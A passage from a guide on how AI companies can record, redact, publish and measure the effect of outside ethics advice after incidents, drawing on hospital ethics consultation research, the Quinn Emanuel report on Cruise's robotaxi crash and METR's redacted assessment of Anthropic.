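| What the service records | Chart, 2000 | Chart, 2017–18 | Internal file, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed description or analysis | 29% | 51.6% | 65.3% |
| Brief notation | 43% | 29.2% | 25.4% |
| Nothing | 28% | 19.3% | 9.3% |

The average ethics consultation service records 80.7 percent of its cases in the patient's chart and 90.7 percent in its own internal files. More than two-thirds of hospitals record every case in the chart, but 14.2 percent record none there. Chart notes have become more common and much more detailed since 2000, while internal files have not changed significantly.

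Small hospitals account for much of the gap. Those with fewer than 100 beds leave 35.7 percent of cases out of the chart, compared with roughly 8 to 12 percent in larger hospitals. The larger hospitals also handle nearly all the cases, so probably closer to 90 percent of all US consultations are recorded in a chart. A service that sees one or two cases a year has little chance to get into the habit of writing notes. An AI company with few incidents will have the same problem, so it should agree on a form before it needs one.

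*Ethics Documentation in the EMR* (electronic medical record), by Repenshek and Kuhnel (2020), explains that ASBH's standard has become stricter. In 1998 ASBH accepted either the chart or "some other permanent record". Since 2011 it has called for a chart note, with rare exceptions, whenever the patient's participation is ethically relevant or the consultation will materially affect care. A service that never writes chart notes probably falls short of this standard even if its internal files are excellent, because a doctor covering on Sunday can't read them.

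### A template, field by field

Repenshek and Kuhnel, who work on ethics for two large hospital systems, Ascension and CHI Health, list ten fields that appeared in the templates of both Ascension and a third system, Hospital Sisters. The right-hand column shows what a consultant might enter in the stroke case.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Requested assistance | Help with a disagreement about stopping treatment |
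| Discipline requesting | Nursing |
| Question or concern, as the requester stated it | "Are we only prolonging her dying?" |
| Pertinent clinical information | Aged 81, stroke, three weeks on a ventilator |
| Disciplines engaged in the consultation | Medicine, nursing, ethics |
| Applicable ethics policies | Withdrawing treatment; surrogate decisions |
| Patient's preferences | Her remarks after a brother's death, as her daughter recalls them |
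| Reason for the consultation | Conflict between family and clinicians |
| Category of consultation | End of life |
| Summary of the ethical analysis | Who may decide, which options are acceptable, and why |

Nearly all the fields use drop-down menus instead of free text. This makes cases easier to compare, and Repenshek and Kuhnel also want to avoid "risk-associated variance" in the chart. But menus can't easily capture the unusual fact that explains a case. The Sunday doctor wouldn't learn from "Conflict between family and clinicians" that the son was still relying on a forecast from the first week, so the consultant would have to put that in the summary.

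None of the ten fields is specifically for a recommendation, a disagreement among the consultants or a follow-up date. CHI Health's template, by contrast, sets out the recommendations in bold type. It follows a format that clinicians already use to brief one another: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It also gives the consultant's contact details for readers with questions.

Repenshek and Kuhnel report, without giving figures, that users of the CHI Health template like it and save time. They also say researchers still need to find out how people outside the ethics service understand the notes.

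### Scoring a written consultation

Robert Pearlman, Ellen Fox and colleagues at the VA developed the Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool, published in 2016, to grade these records. Trained raters read the record of a case and consider four elements: the ethics question, the information specific to the case, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. They then judge the consultation as a whole. Adding up points instead could let a record pass because its question was well worded, even if its recommendation was indefensible.

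A scoring tool is reliable if different raters give the same record similar scores. The developers had done only preliminary testing when they published the tool, and they recommended more. Fox planned to score 300 written records as part of the national survey. Those scores would have shown how ordinary hospitals perform, but scoring was not among the seven research questions that she and her colleagues listed when they published the survey's main results in 2021. An AI company can use the four elements as a checklist, but shouldn't put much weight on small differences in scores.

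Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that the advice was good. In the stroke case, a consultant might write a clear, well-argued note without ever asking what the neurologist told the son, and raters could not know what was missing. A panel advising an AI company should therefore list the evidence it did not get as well as the evidence it used.

### Who may read the records

*Documenting Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Porter, 2021) draws on Amanda Porter's work as an ethics consultant in three Canadian provinces. Most requests for her advice came from staff, who often received a copy of her report. She also saved her reports on the ethics programme's secure site, but only some went into patients' charts. Porter asks whether services should tell patients that a report exists, and whether administrators, outside reviewers or the public should be able to read it.

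The main argument for wider access is accountability. A family that reads the consultant's reasons can correct a mistake about what the patient wanted. Colleagues can learn from a hard case, and a reviewer can notice if a service nearly always sides with the doctors.

Staff may speak less freely if others will read what they said. A committee at a hospital in Halifax, Nova Scotia, debated whether staff would see a written report as a breach of trust, especially if it named them and reached people who had not been at the meeting. Members also noticed that hospital policy kept several subjects out of patients' charts, including disagreements between team members and shortages of resources. People often call an ethics service about these subjects. A consultant who followed the policy strictly could write an accurate note that left out the dispute.

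Some members of the committee wondered whether written reports might stop staff from asking for help. Porter suspects that many clinicians find a record reassuring, and she calls for research. The American figures weakly support her view. Large hospitals record about nine in ten cases in the patient's chart, yet they account for nearly all the growth in consultations since 2000. But these hospitals also have larger ethics staffs, which could mask a deterrent effect.

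Another worry is that records of the advice could be used in lawsuits. Some US states protect ethics consultation reports from use in court, and Porter asks whether Canadian provinces should do the same. Several provinces already protect some information about quality improvement so that staff will report errors without fear. But a patient with a good claim may lose evidence as a result. A fair compromise would protect what people said while thinking a case through, but not the facts or the final recommendation.

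AI advisors should not assume that any such law protects their notes. They should tell everyone they interview that a court might order the notes disclosed, and they must not destroy notes to keep them out of a lawsuit. It is safer to leave out unnecessary personal details and to limit who sees the rest. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. A small panel could manage with three: public, shared with the company, and panel only.

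The arguments for secrecy in hospitals are also weaker for AI incidents. A patient's chart is full of intimate facts, and she may be identifiable even if her name is removed. But a company can usually explain why it chose a general notice without including any user's personal details, so secrecy would mainly protect the company.

### Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), published an unusually full account of how it failed to be open about a crash. On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped briefly. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

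Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, saying Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel began work the day after the suspension. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and Cruise paid for the report, according to Welch (2024), *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*.

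The lawyers had unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents. They interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but they did not interview the regulators. For the disputed meetings, they therefore relied on the company's side and on records from the time. They found that:

- More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.
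- Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept both regulators from seeing it clearly, but nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.
- Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before its car hit the woman. It was still doing so that afternoon, hours after staff had the full video.
- The company's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for preparing them.

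Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that employees meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. The report includes evidence on both sides, so readers can judge this conclusion for themselves. Employees had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the meeting and had shown it to city officials without technical trouble, but there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

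On January 25, 2024, Cruise filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, another of its regulators, and released it to the public (Cruise, 2024). A judge at the commission had ordered the company to submit the report by January 30, so the filing was not fully voluntary. Quinn Emanuel had marked the pages as protected by attorney-client privilege, but a company can evidently publish privileged material when it has a strong enough reason, such as getting its permits back.

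Cruise also released a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, with confidential business information removed. The released version includes the findings that the software misjudged the side of the impact and that a map error contributed. But Cruise blacked out much of the explanation of how the car detects collisions, so an outside engineer can't fully check the analysis. Cruise did not say in its announcement whether Exponent thought the redactions mattered.

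Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations. Its chief executive and several other leaders had already left. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's complaint about its incomplete reports. Two months later, federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

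The admission doesn't prove that Quinn Emanuel hid anything. The firm had reported the omissions, and it had concluded only that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead, not that nobody had one. But a reader who remembered just that the lawyers had cleared Cruise would have been badly misinformed. Advisors should write their own summaries partly to preserve qualifications like this one.

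Cruise had asked Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the media. The firm's recommendations concern leadership, training and reporting. They don't address what Cruise owed the injured woman, a question the company would have needed to put to a moral advisor.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Readers of the Quinn Emanuel report could see much of the evidence but had reason to question the firm's independence. METR's work at Anthropic had almost the opposite problem. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified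 tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what was left out. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

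Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because METR was studying whether AI research is speeding up dangerously, and publishing methods that speed it up could make the danger worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had also explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and that outside evaluators could examine it on the public's behalf.

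The same redaction can protect both the public and the company's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which mattered more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so the public should not have to rely on opaque judgment. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports her argument because readers can't consider those interpretations without seeing the evidence.

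Redacting moral advice can do even more damage, because readers can judge it only by its reasons.

An earlier report by Anthropic shows how a public version can mislead without containing a false statement. In the public version, from August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. A reader of the public version would probably have thought that Anthropic was further below two, and more certain of being below it, than the private version indicated.

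The public learned this because METR had read both versions and could publish. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in its May review of an earlier Anthropic report: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

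METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text. For an assessment of four AI companies earlier in 2026, METR says each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could release, but none had editorial control. The second arrangement is much better for an advisory panel because the panel can mark where facts have been left out, while readers can't tell when an executive has softened a sentence.

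METR's disclosures about redactions have also been useful when little was missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed three kinds of redacted material, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. A disclosure like this takes a few lines and saves readers from guessing what was removed and whether it mattered.

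### A record for an AI advisory panel

An AI panel can borrow the hospital template's fixed fields and METR's practice of describing what is missing. The example continues the chatbot case, with three advisors.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the company contact each affected user, send everyone a general notice, or do neither? |
| Evidence seen | A random sample of 500 conversations, interviews with six employees, and replies from 17 of the 30 people we wrote to |
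| Evidence refused | An engineer's email, sent nine days before the launch. The company claimed legal privilege. We received the test result it described, but not the email. |
| Options | Staff read conversations to find affected users; software finds them; general notice; no notice |
| Recommendation | Use software to find the accounts, and send each user a message that a psychiatrist has checked |
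| Dissent | One advisor prefers a general notice, because users have not agreed to any search of their conversations, even by software |
| Company response | Rejected. In a trial, the software missed a third of the known cases. The company will send a general notice by Friday and pay for a helpline. |
| Review date | Six months after the response, with an early check after one week on how many people have opened the notice |

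The advisors should complete and sign everything above the company's response before reading that response. Otherwise they may be tempted to change their recommendation to one the company will accept. An administrator outside the company keeps a dated copy, and anyone who later corrects the record adds a dated note instead of changing the original. The company can meet its duty to respond by filling in the response field.

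In the example, the early check could change the decision. If few people open the notice, the company's objection to the software looks weaker, because finding two-thirds of the affected users would be better than reaching hardly any.

The record goes to the person leading the response and to the board committee responsible for safety. Interview notes and drafts stay in the panel's own file, much as a hospital consultant's notes stay out of the chart. The administrator should also keep a log with one line for each case. After several incidents, the log might show that the company always refuses the same kind of evidence, which nobody would notice from a single record.

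### Rules for publication and redaction

The full record will often contain details that the public doesn't need. The terms of reference should therefore provide for a separate public summary, under rules like these:

1. The advisors write a summary of about two pages that covers every field in the record, including the evidence refused and any dissent. The company has five working days to point out factual errors and request redactions, but it cannot edit the text.
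2. The company may redact only the following:
   - details that could identify a user or a junior employee
   - instructions that would help someone repeat the harm
   - confidential legal advice
   - technical or commercial secrets that would give competitors substantial help
3. The advisors mark each redaction where it occurs, give the reason and describe what is missing as fully as they safely can. For a secret number, the company offers a range.
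4. The advisors state whether the redactions change the meaning. The company cannot remove or reword this statement.
5. If the advisors think a redaction falls outside the permitted grounds, the referee who settles disputes over access decides within three working days.
6. The company publishes the summary with its own response within 30 days of giving that response. If publication would expose a security weakness, the 30 days start when someone has repaired it. People who were harmed and gave evidence receive a copy the day before.
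7. If the company misses the date, the advisors may publish the summary themselves, as DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish their annual reports. This right continues after their appointment ends.

For the fourth rule, the advisors could choose one of three statements:

- "The missing material does not affect our conclusions."
- "The missing material is important to our conclusions, and readers cannot fully check them without it."
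- "Without the missing material, this summary is misleading."

Sato's comment on GPT-5 matches the first statement, and METR's assessment of Anthropic would need the second. The third would suit a summary that kept "not yet by a factor of 2" but left out the company's admission that it might already have exceeded that factor. Most companies would probably restore the admission to avoid the third statement.

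Commercial secrecy is the easiest of the four grounds to abuse, because nearly any fact about a model could help a competitor a little. In the chatbot case, the company might want to withhold the software's failure rate as a trade secret. The referee could let the company withhold how the software works, but not that it missed a third of known cases, since readers need that number to judge the company's reason for rejecting the advice.

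Like the company's written replies, the summary could become evidence in a lawsuit, especially if the advisors describe events that are still in dispute. They can reduce the risk by leaving those events to the investigators' report and writing conditionally, for example, "If managers saw the test result before the launch, the company owes these users an apology as well as a warning." The company can publish that sentence without admitting that any manager saw the result.

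## Measuring whether the advice changed anything

A company can respond publicly to every recommendation and still do what it had already planned. Knowing whether advice made a difference requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Researchers have tried to do this for hospital ethics consultation in a handful of randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to receive a consultation or not. The trials leave much doubt about whether consultation works, and an AI company could easily repeat their mistakes.

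### How many hospitals evaluate their service

Fox and colleagues asked active ethics services whether they had a formal evaluation process that collected and analysed data on their consultations. The share with one fell from 28 percent in 2000 to 19.1 percent in 2017–18, while the number of consultations nationwide almost doubled. The share was 51 percent among major teaching hospitals and zero among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds.

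About a quarter of the hospitals that described their formal evaluation process relied entirely on members of the ethics service discussing their own past cases. Only 14.1 percent mentioned a review by an ethics expert from outside the service, and 7.6 percent mentioned surveying the people who took part. If those answers are typical, fewer than 3 percent of active services had an outsider check their work.

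Small hospitals have too few cases for statistical analysis, but they could ask an outsider to review each one. Most AI companies could do the same with their incidents.

### The largest trial

In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues published a trial of 551 adults in intensive care at seven US hospitals. According to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, nurses identified patients whose care involved a conflict over values, such as a family that wanted aggressive treatment when the doctors favoured comfort care. A computer then assigned 278 patients to a group whose doctors would be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care.

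| Result | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 173 (63%) | 156 (57.8%) |
| Days in hospital, among those who died | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Days in intensive care, among those who died | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Days on a ventilator, among those who died | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Days of artificial nutrition or hydration, among those who died | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Among patients who died, those in the consultation group spent on average 2.95 fewer days in hospital and 1.44 fewer in intensive care. The researchers reported that these differences and the one in ventilator days were statistically significant, but that the difference in nutrition was not. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the federal body that funded the trial, 87 percent of the staff,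 patients and surrogates interviewed agreed that the consultations were helpful.

Many patients did not get what the computer had assigned them. Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group (76 percent) had a consultation, and 77 of the 273 in the usual-care group (28 percent) had one anyway, because any member of the team could still ask for it. The researchers analyzed all patients in their original groups. This was the right choice, because the doctors who refused a consultation may have had unusual patients, but it probably made any real effect look smaller than it was.

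### Why counting only the patients who died is risky

Random assignment makes two whole groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Schneiderman's team planned from the outset to compare lengths of stay among the patients who died, but nobody could identify those patients until after the assignment. If consultation affects who dies in hospital, the patients who died in one group may differ from those who died in the other.

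Suppose that 50 patients in a usual-care group die after an average of 12 days in intensive care. In the consultation group, 50 similar patients also die after an average of 12 days, but the consultations lead the families of five more patients to stop treatment on the second day. Those five die, though they would otherwise have survived to leave hospital. The average stay among those who died in the consultation group is therefore about 11 days, although the other 50 patients left intensive care no sooner than those in usual care.

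In Schneiderman's trial, 17 more patients died in the consultation group than in the usual-care group. These extra deaths can't explain all of the difference in hospital and intensive-care days. Even if all 17 patients had died on the day they joined the trial, their deaths would have lowered the average hospital stay by only about 1.1 days. But they could have produced about half of the difference in intensive-care days.

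Other changes could also distort the comparison. For example, a consultation might help a patient who has been in hospital for two months move to a hospice. Because the trial followed people only until they left hospital, that patient would count as a survivor, and the two-month stay would be left out of the average for those who died. The published totals don't show how often this happened.

An AI company would make a similar mistake if it measured how quickly its products returned to service after an incident and counted only those that returned. Advisors who persuaded it to abandon its most troubled product would seem to have made products return faster, because the abandoned one would not be counted. The company should decide which incidents to count before it knows how they end, and then count all of them.

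### Consultation before a conflict

Schneiderman also worked on a trial of a more active approach. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013) studied 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital. A trained ethicist joined 174 of these cases automatically, without waiting for a request or a disagreement. The ethicist visited the patient and family, looked for open or hidden conflicts, and followed the case until the patient left.

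The ethicist's involvement made no measurable difference. Among the 108 patients who died, the typical hospital stay was 23 days with the ethicist and 21 without, and both groups spent 11 days in intensive care. Treatment cost about $167,000 with the ethicist and $165,000 without. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because it was small and again relied on patients who died.

The most plausible explanation for the different results is that Schneiderman's consultants had a conflict to work on, while Andereck's ethicist often did not. This supports tying an AI company's automatic triggers to signs of a real moral question, such as disagreement among reviewers, not just to how long an incident has lasted.

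### Two definitions of consensus

A trial in Taiwan measured whether people had reached a consensus on the goal of treatment, an outcome closer to the purpose of ethics consultation. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, studied 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units after a doctor or nurse had asked for a consultation. They assigned 33 patients to receive one and 29 to usual care, which could include family meetings and social workers.

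The reported difference was enormous. There was a consensus for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group (84.9 percent) and for only 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group (24.1 percent). But the researchers defined consensus differently in each group:

- **Consultation group:** someone followed any of the acceptable options that the consultant had suggested.
- **Usual-care group:** the patient or family and the clinical team agreed on an option.

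The first definition measures whether people followed the advice. Suppose the consultant in the stroke case said that continuing treatment and stopping it were both acceptable. Whatever the doctors did next would count as consensus, even if the son was still furious. In the usual-care group, an equally angry son would mean no consensus. Some of the difference between the groups must come from real agreement, but nobody can tell how much.

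Chen and colleagues also asked only nurses and doctors whether there was a consensus. They recognised that this could look like hospital staff reporting their own success, but answered that the staff did not know the question would be used to measure effectiveness. That reduces one kind of bias, but a nurse may still not know that a quiet relative disagrees.

The length-of-stay results have the advantage of including all the patients, not only those who died. The median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 without, a gap of 45 days. Counted from when the conflict arose, the medians were 7 and 21 days, a gap of 14. Medians can't be subtracted exactly, but this suggests that the usual-care patients had already been in hospital much longer when someone asked for help, and a consultation can't shorten the time before it begins.

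### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, searched for every controlled study of ethics consultation for adults published up to September 2018. Its review, *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (2019), found four trials among more than 12,000 records, including the three described above. The fourth was a pilot with 70 patients at one hospital, which Schneiderman published in 2000. Patients who died after consultation had spent nine fewer days in intensive care than those who died without it.

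The Cochrane review rated its certainty in the evidence "very low", the lowest of four grades, for every outcome the trials reported. The trials were small, two of them measured outcomes that they did not report, and staff inevitably knew which patients had a consultation. The reviewers also recalculated some results. The 2003 trial found 1.44 fewer days in intensive care, but the reviewers' 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 3.38 fewer days to 0.50 more, which includes no difference. The original researchers had found the same result statistically significant. The two calculations may disagree because a few very long stays can distort an average.

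When the reviewers combined the four trials, the risk of death was 10 percent higher with consultation, and the interval ran from 1 percent lower to 23 percent higher. The increase is uncertain, and even if it were real it would not necessarily be bad, because some patients in intensive care would rather die than have more treatment. To judge the figure, researchers would have to know what each patient wanted, but the trials did not record that in a usable way.

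The Cochrane review also gives more detail on how families and staff saw the service. In Andereck's trial, 74.8 percent of patients and surrogates in the ethicist's group rated their care highly, compared with 83.6 percent under usual care. Among staff, the figures were 86.1 percent in the ethicist's group and 81.4 percent under usual care. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the 2003 trial, about seven in ten relatives and eight in ten staff agreed with the decision reached, and 29 percent of relatives found the consultation stressful. Families in a painful dispute may be unhappy whatever a consultant does, but the reviewers also raise the possibility that a hospital-run service leans towards satisfying hospital staff.

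A grade of "very low" means we can't tell from the evidence whether consultation works. Selena Au, a critical care physician in Calgary who led another review, is more hopeful about much the same evidence. Her team included 16 studies and found that people reached consensus more often with consultation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical ethics consultations significantly reduce ICU length of stay*. In Relias Media's *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent*, Au said that "there may be benefit, and there is low signal for harm." That is a fair reason for a hospital to keep offering consultations, but it is too weak to support a claim that they improve decisions.

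### More recent trials

Research since 2019 has not resolved the question. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still draws on the 2003 and San Francisco trials. Two newer trials tested ways of helping staff with ethical questions rather than advice on particular cases.

*Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned nine Swedish hospital wards to hold ethics discussions or not. Staff on five of the wards met once a month for six months to discuss a difficult case, and 58 people across all nine wards completed every questionnaire. The discussions made no overall difference to moral distress, the frustration and guilt that people feel when something stops them from acting on their values. Staff on the discussion wards rated their ward's ethical climate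 higher than other staff did, but part of that gap came from falling ratings on the wards without discussions.

*Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients* (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite pattern in Ghent, Belgium. Psychologists coached doctors in ten departments on leading their teams through ethical decisions. The ethical climate did not change, but doctors wrote more orders not to intubate or resuscitate patients whose treatment their colleagues thought excessive. Among these patients, 29.7 percent had such an order with coaching and 19.6 percent without.

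The Ghent researchers calculated that they needed 605 of these patients but could analyse only 83. Those percentages represent 11 of 37 patients and 9 of 46. They reported that coaching multiplied the odds of an order by 4.24, with an interval from 4.21 to 4.27, which is implausibly narrow for so few people. A simple calculation from the same counts, without the adjustments in their model, gives odds about 1.7 times as high, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 4.8. A company counting 20 recommendations should be at least as suspicious of a precise-looking result.

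### Choosing what to measure

The four trials in the Cochrane review used 41 different outcome measures between them. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) found the same inconsistency across 48 studies of all kinds, few of which used a validated measurement tool. The choice of measure matters because each of the popular ones can improve while decisions get worse.

| Hospital measure | How it can mislead | Equivalent at an AI company |
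|---|---|---|
| Shorter stays and lower costs | Stopping treatment saves money whether or not the patient wanted to stop | A faster relaunch |
| Satisfaction | People tend to like advice that agrees with them | Executives' ratings of the advisors |
| Consensus | The weaker side may have given up | Agreement among managers |
| Staff distress | Staff can feel better about a bad decision | Employee morale |

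Cost is the most tempting of these measures. Among patients who died in the 2003 trial, care cost an average of $24,938 in the consultation group and $30,184 in the usual-care group. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients*, the researchers estimated that a consultation service would save a hospital with 40 intensive-care beds $157,380. Among patients who survived, neither costs nor lengths of stay differed between the groups.

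In the stroke case, removing the ventilator two weeks earlier would save the hospital the same amount of money whether or not the mother would have wanted it, so the savings can't show that the decision was right. If the ethics service also uses the savings to defend its budget, its consultants have a reason to prefer stopping treatment. A physician commenting on the trial for Relias Media recalled the mother of a dying young woman asking, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

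Satisfaction is easy to measure, which is one reason so many studies use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor may be satisfied because the consultant endorsed the doctor's own suggestion. A family may be dissatisfied with an excellent consultation because the decision went against them. Ellen Fox warned in the Relias Media article on effectiveness that easy measures such as the requester's satisfaction can create "perverse incentives" and harm quality elsewhere. In an AI incident, the requesters are the company's executives, who will probably give their highest ratings to advisors who let them relaunch.

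Satisfaction surveys can still be useful if they ask about what people can judge, such as whether the advisor listened and described their view accurately. The company should survey the people harmed and employees who opposed the final decision, not only managers. Even careful research can leave some of these people out. For *The VALUE Study* (2026), researchers in Rome asked 28 healthcare professionals about the value of their hospital's ethics service and how to evaluate it, but they didn't interview any patients or relatives.

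Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do we understand the intervention?* that researchers should spell out how a service is supposed to work before deciding what to measure. Group discussions that aim to make nurses more aware of moral questions need a different test from an ethicist who tries to prevent conflicts in intensive care. For the stroke case, a good measure would be whether the treatment matched what the mother had said she wanted.

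The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. If the moral advisor in the chatbot case recommends warning users, the company should measure how many affected users received the warning, how soon, and whether they understood it. If a security specialist recommends a monitoring system for agents, the company should measure how many attempted intrusions the system stops in a test. The advisors should write a measure for each recommendation before the company replies.

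### A register of recommendations

Most AI companies will have too few serious incidents for a trial, but they can still keep a register that tracks each recommendation from the advisors' report to the finished change.

In an invented example, a company's advisors make 20 recommendations over a year. The company was already planning to do 8 of them and accepts all 8. The other 12 are new, and it accepts 7 of those.

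| What happened | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| The company already planned to do it | 8 |
| New, accepted and carried out within six months | 4 |
| New, accepted but not carried out within six months | 3 |
| New and rejected | 5 |
| Total | 20 |

The company can truthfully announce that it accepted 15 of 20 recommendations, or 75 percent. But in the same year, the advice could have changed what the company did only where it was new and the company acted on it, which is 4 of 12, or 33 percent. A company should publish the whole table so that readers don't have to rely on whichever percentage the company prefers.

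The lower figure has limits too. Some of the five rejections may have been wise, so a company should not aim for 100 percent. Advisors could also raise their score by recommending small, easy changes. The eight matching recommendations may have had some value, for instance if a manager was about to cancel one of those plans. With only 12 new recommendations, one more success would raise the rate by 8 percentage points, so reporting "4 of 12" is better than comparing percentages from year to year.

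To separate new advice from old plans, the company has to record its plans before it hears the advice. Otherwise a manager who likes a recommendation may sincerely remember having thought of it first. The note the company leaves with the outside administrator should therefore cover all its plans, not just its preferred option, and the company should write it before the advisors' first interview. The company should add a second note just before the advisors report, because a good question in an interview can change a plan weeks before any formal recommendation. A change between the two notes suggests that the advisors had some influence, though it may instead be due to something the investigators found in the same weeks.

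A company could get around this by listing every action it can think of in its first note. An item should therefore count as an existing plan only if it names a specific action, a person responsible and a date. "Explore ways to support affected users" would not count. The administrator, not the company, should decide whether a recommendation matches an existing plan.

An entry for the chatbot case might look like this:

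| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Staff the helpline day and night for six months |
| Plan before the advice | Helpline open on weekdays for one month, run by the head of support, starting Friday |
| New or already planned | New, because it adds nights, weekends and five months |
| Importance, as the advisors rated it | High |
| Company's answer and reason | Accepted in part: day and night, but for three months, because clinicians are hard to hire |
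| Measure of success | Nine in ten callers reach a clinician within ten minutes |
| Outside check | The checker called at 3 a.m. on two Sundays. A clinician answered once. |
| Status after six months | Partly carried out |

The importance rating prevents a company from offsetting one rejected recommendation to pause a product with five accepted changes to its help pages. The column for reasons follows medical practice. Under the American Medical Association's *Ethics consultations* (2022), hospital administrators as well as doctors should explain why they reject a consultant's advice. After a few years, the reasons may be more useful than the totals. For example, if the company has rejected four recommendations because it was short of clinicians, it should hire more before the next incident.

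### Checking that the change happened

The person who promised a change should not certify that it was made. That person may believe the change is finished because a ticket is marked complete, or may have a bonus that depends on finishing it. The outside auditors whom AI companies have agreed to hire could do this work, since whether a change was made is a question of fact. The advisors are less suitable because they may want their advice to succeed.

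The checker should look for direct evidence, because a policy document shows only that someone wrote a policy. If the company says it warned every affected user, the checker can pick 100 accounts at random from the list and confirm that the message arrived. If the company says someone is always on duty to notify the owners of websites its agents enter, the checker can call that person on a holiday.

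The checker should also return after a year, because a helpline can close or a monitoring system can be switched off once the incident is forgotten. If either happens, the status in the register should change from "complete" to "reversed", with the date.

### What incident counts can show

A company will want to know whether it had fewer incidents after taking the advice. If it had 10 in the six months before and 5 in the six months after, chance alone could fairly easily have halved the number.

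If the underlying rate did not change, each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to occur in either period. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to divide the incidents between the two periods, and 4,944 of them (1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 + 3,003) put five or fewer in the later period. So even if the advice did nothing, a company with 15 incidents would see a fall at least this large about 15 percent of the time (4,944/32,768). This probability is one-sided because it counts only falls, not equally large rises.

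Researchers often ask for a probability below 0.05 before they take a result seriously. If the company started with 10 incidents, the count would have to fall to 3, which has a probability of about 0.046. With larger counts, a smaller percentage drop is enough. A fall from 40 to 20, also a halving, has a probability of only about 0.007.

The calculation assumes that incidents happen independently, and they often don't. One faulty update might cause six of the ten incidents, in which case the company had five separate problems in the first period, and chance becomes an even better explanation. Companies also tend to call in advisors after an unusually bad few months, which are likely to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anyone does.

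A fall that is too large for chance can still have other causes:

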